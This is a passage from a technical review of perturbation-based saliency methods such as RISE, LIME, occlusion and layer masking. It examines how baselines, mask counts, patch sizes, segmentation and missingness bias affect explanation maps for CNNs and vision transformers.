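With p = 0.5, the fish stand out from the background by only 0.031, less than six times the typical error. With p = 0.1, the error doubles but the difference is 19 times as large, so the fish are much easier to see.

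Much of the error at p = 0.5 arises because RISE divides its result by the expected number of masks that leave a pixel visible, while the actual number varies by chance. A background pixel that is visible in 50.5 per cent of the masks gets a value about 1 per cent too high, which is a third of the difference between fish and background. Dividing by the actual number would remove this part of the error.

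When Brunke and colleagues lowered the keep-probability to 0.1, the maps of the real goldfish converged, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768. They also tried keep-probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 with grids from 5 by 5 to 11 by 11. None of the goldfish maps converged at a keep-probability of 0.5 or more. Some converged at lower values, but these maps differed visibly from one another.

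A low keep-probability can also waste runs of the model. In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis on RISE, Sakowicz (2022) points out that some random masks hide the whole picture or none of it, and so carry no information about where the object is. The probability that a mask hides the whole picture is (1 − p) raised to the number of cells, where p is the keep-probability. With p = 0.1, this is 39 per cent for a 3 by 3 grid but only 0.6 per cent for a 7 by 7 grid. Sakowicz proposed a mask generator that rules out both kinds of mask.

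Lowering p also changes the average that RISE estimates. With p = 0.5, RISE measures how much a pixel matters when about half of the photograph is visible, and with p = 0.1, when about a tenth is visible and the baseline fills the rest. So although lowering p made the goldfish map repeatable, it also allowed the baseline to affect the map more.

### Changing the size of the grid

Brunke and colleagues tested grids from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 on a photograph of Yorkshire terriers and one of pugs. Finer grids split the single broad bright area into separate peaks on the individual dogs. They also increased the distance between runs for the terriers but decreased it for the pugs. Brunke and colleagues found no sign that object size determines which grid works best.

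Sakowicz also found that small cells give more precise maps of pictures with several objects. According to the thesis, about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid, while a fine one may need thousands or tens of thousands. With more than 12 cells per side, the maps stayed noisy below about 10,000 masks. The results for the pugs don't fit this pattern. Finer cells may have helped there by hiding some dogs and leaving others visible, which would make the score vary more between masks. Brunke and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

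Repeated runs can show whether a setting gives a stable map, but they can't show which of two settings to use if both give stable maps that disagree. Brunke and colleagues raise this problem for the grid size and the keep-probability, and it also applies to the baseline.

### Maps from five baselines

To compare baselines, Brunke and colleagues replaced the hidden parts of each photograph with one of five images: black, mid-grey, white, the mean colour that preprocessing turns into zeros, or a copy of the photograph blurred with σ = 10. They used 16,384 masks per map as a compromise between accuracy and computation, and excluded photographs whose maps had not converged.

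Brunke and colleagues show four photographs, each with maps from two baselines. In a picture of a group, one baseline led RISE to highlight more of the people than the other did. In a picture of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one baseline and the feet with the other. They conclude that a map can change completely with the baseline.

Leaving out the unconverged photographs was sensible, because two things can make RISE maps differ. One is sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of random masks. The other is baseline dependence, a difference between the averages that RISE is estimating. Let S_A and S_B be maps from independent runs with N masks each and baselines A and B, and let T_A and T_B be the maps that RISE would produce with infinitely many masks. The expected squared distance between the two maps is then

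E‖S_A − S_B‖² = ‖T_A − T_B‖² + (v_A + v_B)/N

where v_A and v_B measure how much the result varies from one mask to the next, added up over all pixels. The second term is the sampling error, and it shrinks as N grows. The first term doesn't contain N, so more masks can't reduce it. If both runs use the same baseline, the first term is zero and only the sampling error is left. This is what the three-run test measured.

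The three-pixel classifier separates baseline dependence from sampling error, because three pixels allow only eight masks and a user can run them all. The RISE maps for a black baseline and a white baseline still differ by 1.22 in L2 distance.

Brunke and colleagues could have made the same comparison for ResNet-50, since they had a distance measure and several converged maps per photograph. But they don't report whether maps from different baselines were further apart than maps from repeated runs. They also don't report how many photographs they looked at before choosing the four, or in how many the highlighted regions moved.

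The displayed maps may exaggerate the changes, because each one was stretched separately to the range from 0 to 1 before colouring. If a baseline raises the value of a bird's feet, the wing looks dimmer even if its own value hasn't changed. Stretching preserves the order of the pixels, so a change in which region is brightest is real, but the colours can't show how large it is.

The maps show that neutral baselines don't guarantee agreement. A neutral baseline gets a near-zero score when it fills the whole image, but RISE almost never gives the network such an image. Its masks mix the photograph with the baseline, and a near-zero score for pure white or pure blur is little evidence of how the network responds to half a bird surrounded by either.

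### RISE against Grad-CAM

Brunke and colleagues then used deletion to compare RISE with Grad-CAM, which makes its maps without a baseline. They replaced one pixel at a time until none of the photograph was left, which takes 50,176 steps per curve. Like Samek and colleagues, they measured the area over the curve, where a larger area is better.

With the mean colour as the baseline, Grad-CAM did better on a photograph of a chimpanzee and RISE did better on one of a beacon. Both curves ended near zero, so the baseline met the usual condition for neutrality. The split isn't surprising, since RISE could lose on many photographs and still have the small average lead over Grad-CAM reported in the original paper.

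The more important result comes from a photograph of a flamingo, for which they kept both maps and changed only the replacement:

| Test | Replacement | Better map |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Mean colour | Grad-CAM |
| Deletion | Blur, σ = 10 | RISE |
| Insertion | Blur, σ = 10 | Grad-CAM |

Neither map changed between these tests, so sampling error in the RISE map can't explain the reversal. The deletion test adds no randomness, because both replacements are fixed images. Brunke and colleagues report similar reversals with other baselines.

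In a linear model, deletion and insertion under the same blur would always rank the same map higher, so this disagreement could not occur. In ResNet-50, the effect of a pixel depends on which others are visible. A map can therefore identify the pixels whose removal sharply lowers the class score but be worse at identifying a set that is enough to restore it.

Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur for deletion because they expected it to leave the score high. For the flamingo, however, the score fell sooner with blur than with the mean colour, giving RISE's map a larger area over the curve. This may be partly because Brunke and colleagues used a stronger blur (σ = 10) than the σ = 5 they attribute to the original paper. Blur hardly lowered the score for the albatross that Hama and colleagues tested. The effect evidently varies with the photograph and the strength of the blur.

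Brunke and colleagues also object to averaging these scores over a dataset without adjusting for the network's original output. A photograph to which the network gives a probability of 0.9 can have a much larger area over the curve than one to which it gives 0.4, so photographs on which the network is confident count for more in the average. This can change which method has the better average, though it can't reverse the result for a single photograph.

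A few selected photographs can't show how often changing the baseline changes which method scores best, or whether it would change which scores best on average. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) gives an example from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It compares LRP, the plain gradient (Saliency) and Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, on a deletion-type test in which lower scores are better.

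| Method | Uniform noise as replacement | Blur as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first. The reversals are therefore not limited to RISE, Grad-CAM or photographs of birds. Picard and colleagues have since compared more methods on ImageNet with eleven baselines and also found that deletion rankings depend strongly on the baseline.

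### Scoring a map with its own baseline

In a linear model, a map always gets the best possible deletion score when the test uses the baseline that produced the map. Brunke and colleagues concluded that RISE gets no similar advantage on ResNet-50. They had made its flamingo map with the mean colour, but the area over the deletion curve was larger, meaning a better score, when the test used blur.

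This comparison can't answer the question because it evaluates the same map with different tests. Some baselines make the model's class score fall quickly for almost any map, and others make it fall slowly. If the map gets a higher evaluation score under blur, that may only mean that blur is an easier test for this photograph.

The three-pixel classifier is a counterexample to the reasoning of Brunke and colleagues. Its grey map has the full advantage of matching, because it scores 0.6 in the grey deletion test and no ranking of the three pixels can score lower. Yet the same map scores better under white (−0.9), which by their reasoning would mean that matching does not help.

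A valid test keeps the replacement in the deletion run fixed and varies the baseline used to make the map. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, did this with Shapley values on a ResNet-50. They divided each photograph into about 25 regions and filled removed regions with the dataset's mean colour, content from a random training image, a colour drawn from the photograph itself, or an automatic fill based on the surrounding pixels. They then scored every kind of map under every kind of replacement by the area between the insertion and deletion curves, where a larger area is better.

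The matching map scored highest for three of the four replacements. For the fourth, a colour from the photograph, maps made with training images scored 0.0015 higher. A mismatch lowered the score by at most 0.072. For example, when the test used the automatic fill, matching Shapley maps scored 0.47 and those made with the mean colour scored 0.40.

Matching therefore helps in a real network, but even the mismatched Shapley maps in this benchmark scored higher (0.40) than LRP (0.35), which uses no replacement. A gap smaller than about 0.07 between two occlusion methods could come from matching alone. These figures are for Shapley values with large regions, and the benefit of matching may be larger or smaller for RISE. Measuring it would require making a RISE map with each of the five baselines and scoring all five maps under every baseline.

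### Whether to stop using these methods

Brunke and colleagues conclude that input perturbation methods are unreliable for understanding a CNN's predictions and that the available ones "should not be used in practice". This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested one network and one method of making occlusion maps, and illustrated the effect of the baseline with a few photographs.

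The convergence results apply only to methods that use random samples. Zeiler and Fergus's sliding patch visits a fixed set of positions, so with a fixed baseline it produces the same map every time. For RISE, the three-run test partly addresses the problem. If the runs produce the same map, sampling error is small, but if the maps differ, the user needs more masks or another setting. The test takes a lot of computation, but it identifies unreliable maps.

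Baseline dependence is harder to deal with because a map can pass the three-run test even when its bright regions result from the choice of baseline. A user can make maps with several baselines and look for regions that stay important in all of them. If the bird's wing is bright with one baseline and dim with another, the user can conclude only that its importance depends on what replaces it. This is some information about the network, but less than most users want from a saliency map.

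Giving up occlusion would also leave some users with few options. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internal layers, which the carmaker with a supplier's network doesn't have. Integrated gradients needs gradients and, like occlusion, a baseline. Other attribution methods have their own settings, whose effects Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied in detail in *SAM*.

Researchers have continued to use RISE. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, lists RISE as an available tool but warns that it typically needs thousands of masks and that random masks may not match realistic tissue regions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. If a method designed for a particular network beats RISE, the paper attributes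 the lead to the method's fit with that network. The results of Brunke and colleagues suggest that the lead could also come from too much sampling error in the RISE map, or from a replacement in the test that favours the other method.

Their warning matters more for rankings. If switching from the mean colour to blur can reverse the order of two unchanged maps, a better score under one replacement is weak evidence that a method is more faithful in general. Papers still use these scores to support new methods. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) reports deletion scores of 0.104 and 0.352 for its method ADAPT-CAM on two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. RISE, the strongest competitor, scored 0.315 and 0.484. Sampling error probably does not explain average gaps this large, but using more masks would not show whether the gaps depend on the replacement.

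Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that a researcher could try several accepted settings and publish the one that favours a preferred method. Their Mean Resilience Rank keeps the scores but uses them to rank the methods across a range of settings, so that a high score under one favourable replacement counts for less.

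## Patch size, random seed and segmentation in other perturbation methods

The baseline is one of several settings that a user has to choose before making a saliency map. Bansal and colleagues varied many of the others, one at a time, for seven attribution methods. Four of the methods use gradients: the bare gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The other three change parts of the image:

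- The sliding patch is Zeiler and Fergus's method, with a square of adjustable size.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the photograph into superpixels, which *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes as patches of similar colour or brightness. It covers many random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which ones are visible. A superpixel's weight in this model is its importance.
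- Meaningful Perturbation, from Fong and Vedaldi, adjusts a mask step by step, looking for a small area whose blurring brings the class score close to zero.

The test used ResNet-50, GoogLeNet (another CNN) and an adversarially trained version of each. Adversarial training alters every training photograph slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to label it correctly anyway. This lowers the share of ImageNet's validation photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly from 76 per cent to 56 per cent. Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

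### How far the maps moved

They measured each map's similarity to a reference map by the rank correlation between pixels, the similarity of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical maps. The edge similarity was high for LIME whatever the seed, probably because the outlines of the superpixels stayed the same.

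They also scored the maps by deletion and insertion, using zero as the replacement value, and by how well each map located the main object. The table shows some of the results for the two versions of ResNet-50. "Insertion spread" is the standard deviation of the insertion score for one photograph as the setting changes, averaged over all photographs.

| Setting varied | SSIM, ordinary | SSIM, adversarially trained | Insertion spread, ordinary | Insertion spread, adversarially trained |
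|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies in SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Patch size, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Patch size, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.149 | 0.086 |
| Random seed in LIME | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Random seed in Meaningful Perturbation | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.056 | 0.023 |

The random seed changed LIME's maps more than any other setting in the table, although it only selects which random sets of superpixels to cover. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME and its variants, lists instability between repeated runs as a known problem. This instability comes from sampling noise, which also kept many RISE maps from converging.

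In Meaningful Perturbation, the seed determines the search's starting mask. Searches with different seeds can end at different masks however long they run, so more computation may not help. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this by always starting from a circle, but Bansal and colleagues object that a circle favours ImageNet, where the object is usually in the middle.

Changing the patch size by one pixel left the maps looking almost the same (0.96). It affected the localisation error much more, with a standard deviation of 0.12 around a mean of 0.46 for the ordinary ResNet-50. This may be because the test scores a location as either right or wrong, so a tiny change can reverse the result.

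### Stable averages and unstable maps

Researchers usually publish the average score over a dataset, which hides most of the effect of the seed. If a new seed changes each photograph's score by a random amount, independently of the others, the changes largely cancel in the average, as they do for RISE's average deletion score. The standard deviation of the average over n photographs is 1/√n times that for a single photograph. For LIME on the ordinary ResNet-50, this gives 0.042/√1735, or about 0.001. The average insertion score is 0.72, and it would probably be the same for every seed when rounded to two decimal places.

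The cancellation doesn't make any single map more reliable. LIME's deletion score for one photograph had a standard deviation of 0.028 between seeds, nearly twice the average lead of 0.015 that RISE had over Grad-CAM in the original RISE paper. A lead of that size on one photograph could easily be due to the choice of seed.

Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of superpixels in LIME moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the random seed. This doesn't mean that it changed individual maps 130 times as much. The seed's effects on different photographs partly cancel in the average, while changes that push most photographs' scores in the same direction don't. With four times as many photographs, the seed's effect on the average would halve and the ratio would roughly double, even if every map stayed the same.

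### Patch size and the scale of the evidence

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of patch size by placing a tennis ball on a black image of 224 by 224 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the maps were blank for patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels. Even the 29-pixel patch covers only about 15 per cent of the ball, and the network still recognised the rest. A map can therefore be blank even when the ball is important, if no single patch removes enough of it to stop the network recognising it.

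In the other version, the ball was 19 pixels wide, and larger patches made the important area look larger than the ball. A 53-pixel patch covers the whole ball at 35 horizontal positions and at least part of it at 71. The map records a drop in the score wherever the patch hides enough of the ball, so the bright area is much wider than 19 pixels. The patch size therefore sets the scale of evidence that the map can show, and the right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know.

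Blank maps also make the SSIM figures harder to interpret, because two blank maps are almost identical. High similarity between maps made with different patch sizes can mean that the map is stable or that none of the patches had any effect.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) found the same trade-off in a network that marks flooded areas on radar images. It used squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide on images of 512 by 512 pixels. The smallest squares gave detailed maps with low values, while the largest gave high values but mixed rivers with the surrounding land. Small squares also take longer, because halving the width of non-overlapping squares quadruples the number of runs.

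### Why adversarially trained networks gave steadier maps

An ordinary network's gradient can change sharply between two nearly identical photographs, and adversarial training reduces this change. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to a photograph, the rank correlation between the gradient maps before and after was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of a photograph, so if those gradients are similar, 50 copies give almost the same map as 800. Meaningful Perturbation also uses gradients, and on the adversarially trained networks its search converged within about 10 steps, compared with the default of 300.

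The advantage was much less consistent for methods that cover a region, which don't use gradients. In the table, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had less similar maps than the ordinary one across the wide range of patch sizes, and LIME's insertion spread was the same for both. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks resist small changes to pixels but not the replacement of whole regions.

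The sizes of the changes support this explanation. Training allowed an L2 distance of at most 3 between the original and altered photographs. If every colour value in a 29 by 29 patch changes by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.3 × √(29 × 29 × 3), or about 15. If the training limit uses the same scale, this is about five times the largest change the network learned to ignore.

### Taking RISE apart

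A method such as RISE combines several choices, and most comparisons change all of them at once. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling separated these choices by starting from RISE and varying how to divide the image, which segments to cover, how many masks to use and which formula to apply to the results.

The experiments used maps for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, made from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. Testing more than 300 combinations took close to a billion network runs. Each map's score was its insertion score minus its deletion score, in percentage points of class probability; higher is better. The maps always used the ImageNet mean colour as the replacement, and the test always used the photograph's own mean colour.

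The table below compares the formulas of RISE, LIME, prediction difference analysis (PDA) and SHAP. PDA takes the average drop in the score when a mask covers a segment, and SHAP weights LIME's linear model so that it approximates Shapley values.

| Segments covered | Masks | RISE | PDA | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Random half | 50 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
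| Random half | 400 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random half | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Very few or nearly all | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 |

With thousands of random masks, the best and worst of the four formulas were only 1.8 points apart. Replacing a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 superpixels raised their scores by 2.2 to 2.9 points when every pixel in a segment received the same value.

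Smoothing helped too. Pihlgren and Främling faded each mask towards its edges and gave each pixel an average of nearby segments' values, weighted by how strongly each segment's mask covered it. If two segments with values of 0.8 and 0.2 cover a pixel equally, the pixel gets 0.5. Smoothing added 1.4 to 2.1 points on the grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 with superpixels.

The title is therefore right that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the formula, but the difference is small. The choice of masks mattered more than any of the three. For RISE's formula, going from 50 to thousands of random masks added 9.6 points, and covering a random half of the segments instead of very few or nearly all added 7.8.

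The formula matters when there are few masks. LIME and SHAP scored only 6.8 with 50 random masks, probably because a linear model of 49 segments has 50 unknowns (49 weights and a constant). With as many unknowns as measurements, the fit can reproduce every measurement exactly, including effects that a linear model should not explain.

The poor results in the last row are probably due to the limited range of masks. There are so many ways to choose three of 49 segments that, even with 8,000 masks, each one covers at most three segments or leaves at most three visible. The maps therefore describe the network's behaviour only near the complete photograph and near the plain baseline, while the test also includes the images in between.

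These three CNNs are old, and results from CNNs may not hold for newer networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) found that rankings of attribution methods on CNNs don't reliably carry over to vision transformers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a test of RISE's grid size on images of manufactured parts. Changing the grid from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 cells worsened the deletion score from 0.656 to 0.989 for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, but hardly changed it for the CNN ResNet18 (0.886 to 0.893). The test used 200 images for the coarse grid and 50 for the finer one, so some of the difference may come from the images.

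Methods that learn from many examples may depend less on the grid. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses the grid only during training, and changing the grid's size had little effect on the results. The trained method gives every pixel its own value.

### Which pixels share credit

LIME measures the effect of a superpixel as a whole and gives all its pixels the same value. If a small but decisive detail shares a superpixel with background, the background gets the same value as the detail. If a superpixel boundary splits the detail, each part may appear unimportant because the network can still use the other. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found that the regions LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the superpixel algorithm.

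Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested this on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify documents and ran LIME, replacing masked segments with black. They segmented the images using two superpixel algorithms (quickshift and SLIC), regular grids, and boxes around the text. Agreement in the table is the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

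| Regions | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one region for the rest | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Superpixels did better than a grid on ImageNet, but here the coarse grid gave steadier maps and a higher insertion score. Superpixels follow changes in colour, which often mark an object's outline in a photograph but break a page of text into fragments. More regions also mean more weights to estimate from the same number of masks. When Telnoff and colleagues combined text boxes with increasingly fine grids, agreement fell from 0.843 to 0.615.

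Segmentation also affected whether LIME exposed a shortcut. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their class. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39, so most users would miss it. This comparison favours text boxes because it includes only documents where LIME with text boxes ranked the code first.

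### Settings that interact with the baseline

The last row of the document table probably shows an effect of the baseline. Adding one region for everything outside the text boxes cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. With text boxes only, the white page apparently stays visible, but with the extra region, LIME and the test can turn it black. The segmentation then determines how much of the image the baseline can replace, so the two insertion scores come from different tests.

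The three-pixel classifier shows how patch size can interact with the baseline. In a linear model, the importance of a patch is the sum of its pixels' importances. With single pixels, black makes pixel 1 the most important and white makes it pixel 2. A two-pixel patch gives these results:

| Replacement | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixels 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mid-grey | 1.0 | 0.7 |
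| White | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The left pair now scores 0.3 higher than the other pair with every flat shade. The weights in each pair add up to −1, so changing the shade changes both scores by the same amount. If the image is instead divided into pixel 1 and a patch of pixels 2 and 3, the ranking depends on the shade again, because pixel 1 has a weight of 1 and the patch's weights add up to −1. Pixel 1 scores higher with black (0.9 against 0.2), and the patch scores higher with white (1.2 against −0.1).

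Schlegel and Hänsch found that patch size can change what a replacement removes. When one of their replacements shuffles the pixels inside each square, the middle of a lake changes little, but a river narrower than the square mixes with the land and disappears. They varied the patch size only with the mean of the background as the replacement, and compared replacements only with 32-pixel squares, so they didn't measure how strongly the two settings interact. A later benchmark varies the number of superpixels and the replacement together.

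Blur radius is itself a baseline setting. When Bansal and colleagues increased it in Meaningful Perturbation, the maps became more scattered for the ordinary ResNet-50 but smoother and more compact for the adversarially trained one.

The replacement also affects how much the seed matters. With a flat colour, the seed determines only which regions to cover, but if the replacement is random, it can also determine what fills them. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, using the CNN InceptionV3 and the same superpixels each time. They replaced superpixels either with their mean colour or with the output of an inpainting network, which generates content to fit the surroundings. The runs agreed more closely on the ranking of the top ten superpixels with mean colour (0.889 on average, where 1 is complete agreement) than with the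 inpainting networks LaMa (0.852) and the older DeepFill (0.723).

Lindl and colleagues suggest that this happens because the content generated for one superpixel depends on which others are missing. LIME then fits a single weight to a superpixel whose replacement changes from mask to mask. They also enlarged the masks by 5 pixels for both inpainting networks, so neighbouring regions overlapped, which may have added to the disagreement.

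## Networks that respond to the covering patch

A patch that looks empty to a person can change a class score by itself. For example, the three-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 1) detects dark stripes, so it gives a plain wall of brightness 0.6 a score of 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0. Covering the middle pixel with black raises the score to 1.2, higher than the 1.1 of the earlier example photograph, because the classifier detects the patch as a dark stripe. An all-black image is a neutral baseline for this classifier, but part of a neutral image can still be strong evidence when it is placed in another picture.

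Missingness bias is a model's tendency to treat the covering patch as evidence for some class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this bias in networks trained on photographs.

### Edges, colours and silhouettes

A CNN's early filters respond to edges, and a patch adds edges wherever its colour differs from its surroundings. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered a square in the middle of a dog photograph and examined the activity in ResNet-50 after its first block of layers. When they filled the square with zeros at every layer, a bright line appeared along its top edge, probably because the sudden change set off edge filters. With a grey square, the covered area itself became active within a few layers. Bias terms add constants there, and activity also spreads inward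 as filters near the border mix in values from outside the square.

Balasubramanian and Feizi divide the effect of a patch into the lost content, the new colour and the shape of the mask. To isolate the shape, they covered objects exactly along their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the image. This removes the silhouette but keeps the covered area and colour the same. For sunglasses and obelisks, covering the object exactly did unusually little extra harm to ResNet-50's accuracy, so the network could apparently use the silhouette. T-shirts were sometimes easier to recognise under the exact mask than under the rearranged one. The test works less well for large objects such as pizzas, because moving the quarters uncovers part of the object.

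An object's silhouette can keep the score high after the object is masked, and a user may then overestimate how much the network relies on the background. The mask's colour can also lower the score. With black masks, ResNet-50 often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse, and the colourful bee-eater for a kite or a vulture.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues measured missingness bias in ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million parameters against ResNet-50's 26 million), on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either in random order or starting with the most or least salient squares on a ResNet-50 saliency map. They painted the removed squares black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S.

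ResNet-50's predictions for the original photographs were spread fairly evenly over the 1,000 classes. When a random half of the squares were black, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed evenly spread. For a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. ViT-S's prediction either stayed the same or changed to a similar class, such as sea slug.

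The skewed predictions alone don't prove that the network responded to the squares. A classifier that has lost all its evidence has to guess, and it may guess the same class every time. Two other results are harder to explain by lost information:

- ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient squares first.
- By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions had largely stopped being related to the original ones. Jain and colleagues measured this with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. ViT-S's new predictions stayed related.

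Balasubramanian and Feizi found that covering random squares lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than covering the most salient squares first. They attribute this to the pattern, because scattered black squares look like a crossword, while salient squares usually form one block. Scattered squares create much more edge. If a random half of the 196 squares is black, about 183 of the 364 borders between neighbouring squares separate a black square from a visible one, which adds about 2,900 pixels of edge. Covering the left half of the image with one block adds only 224 pixels.

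Jain and colleagues found a similar bias when they replaced black with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blur with σ = 10 reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and the blurred images often still showed roughly what the object was. Results were also similar with squares of 14 to 56 pixels, with superpixels and with other CNNs, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though the effect was weaker for very large squares. In photographs with people, covering the people changed ResNet-50's predictions about the other objects more often than it changed ViT-S's.

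### LIME maps in eight colours

LIME covers many regions at once, so its measurements include the network's reaction to the patches. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight patch colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. They compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours and found hardly more agreement than between random rankings. Two random choices of 20 squares out of 196 have about two in common.

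Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, because LIME estimated 196 weights from only 1,000 masks. ViT-S's maps couldn't depend on the colour, because its covered squares were removed instead of being filled in. The maps therefore avoid one arbitrary choice, but they may still be wrong.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether removing the top-ranked squares changed each network's prediction. They used four rankings: the network's own LIME map, the map of a network with the same design but a different training seed, the map of the other type of network, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own map changed the predictions most often, followed by the map from the other seed, while the ResNet-50 map and the random ranking had little effect.

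If covering almost any 20 squares changes the prediction, the test can't distinguish a good map from a bad one, so the ResNet-50 result doesn't prove that its LIME maps were random. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's method did no better than random in the same test. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on partly blackened images, its own LIME map did best.

### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

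Token dropping removes part of an image from a vision transformer without replacing it. In ViT-S, it works as follows.

1. Cut the 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Turn each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers that describes its content, and add a code for its position in the image.
3. Delete the tokens of the patches to be removed. The other tokens keep their position codes.
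4. Pass the remaining tokens through the self-attention layers, which update each token using a weighted average of information from all the tokens present.
5. Calculate the class scores from the result.

The weights in each average add up to one, however many tokens there are. Suppose that, in the first attention layer, one token's average covers three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Deleting the third token raises the other weights to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the third patch is painted black instead, its token still contributes to the average.

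The method can remove only whole tokens. When a superpixel covers part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire token, so the transformer loses slightly more of the image than the CNN does.

A CNN can't do this because it has no position codes. Its filters can't process an image with a hole in it, and closing the hole would put unrelated parts next to each other.

The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with squares painted black. The black squares biased ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. The advantage therefore comes partly from the transformer's greater tolerance of covered areas and partly from token dropping.

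Layer masking, from Balasubramanian and Feizi, is the closest equivalent for CNNs. Before each filter layer, it fills a narrow band around the visible area with averages of neighbouring visible values, so that the filter isn't applied across a sharp edge. It also passes an updated mask to the next layer. ResNet-50 normally ends by averaging over all positions, but layer masking averages over only the visible ones. With this method, ResNet-50 still classified over 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly when half of the squares were removed.

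The table shows ResNet-50's average accuracy as 16 by 16 squares are removed. The last column comes from a separate test of LIME maps made with each method. It gives the accuracy after the 20 top-ranked squares are covered with grey, so a lower value means a better map.

| Method of removal | Random squares first | Most salient squares first | After covering LIME's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.701 |
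| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.609 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.334 |

With layer masking, removing the salient squares first does more harm than removing random ones, as expected. LIME maps made with layer masking do much better than those made with grey, even though the test itself uses grey, which should favour the grey maps. This is probably because ResNet-50's score for the correct class is so low on most of LIME's grey-covered images that LIME has little variation to learn from.

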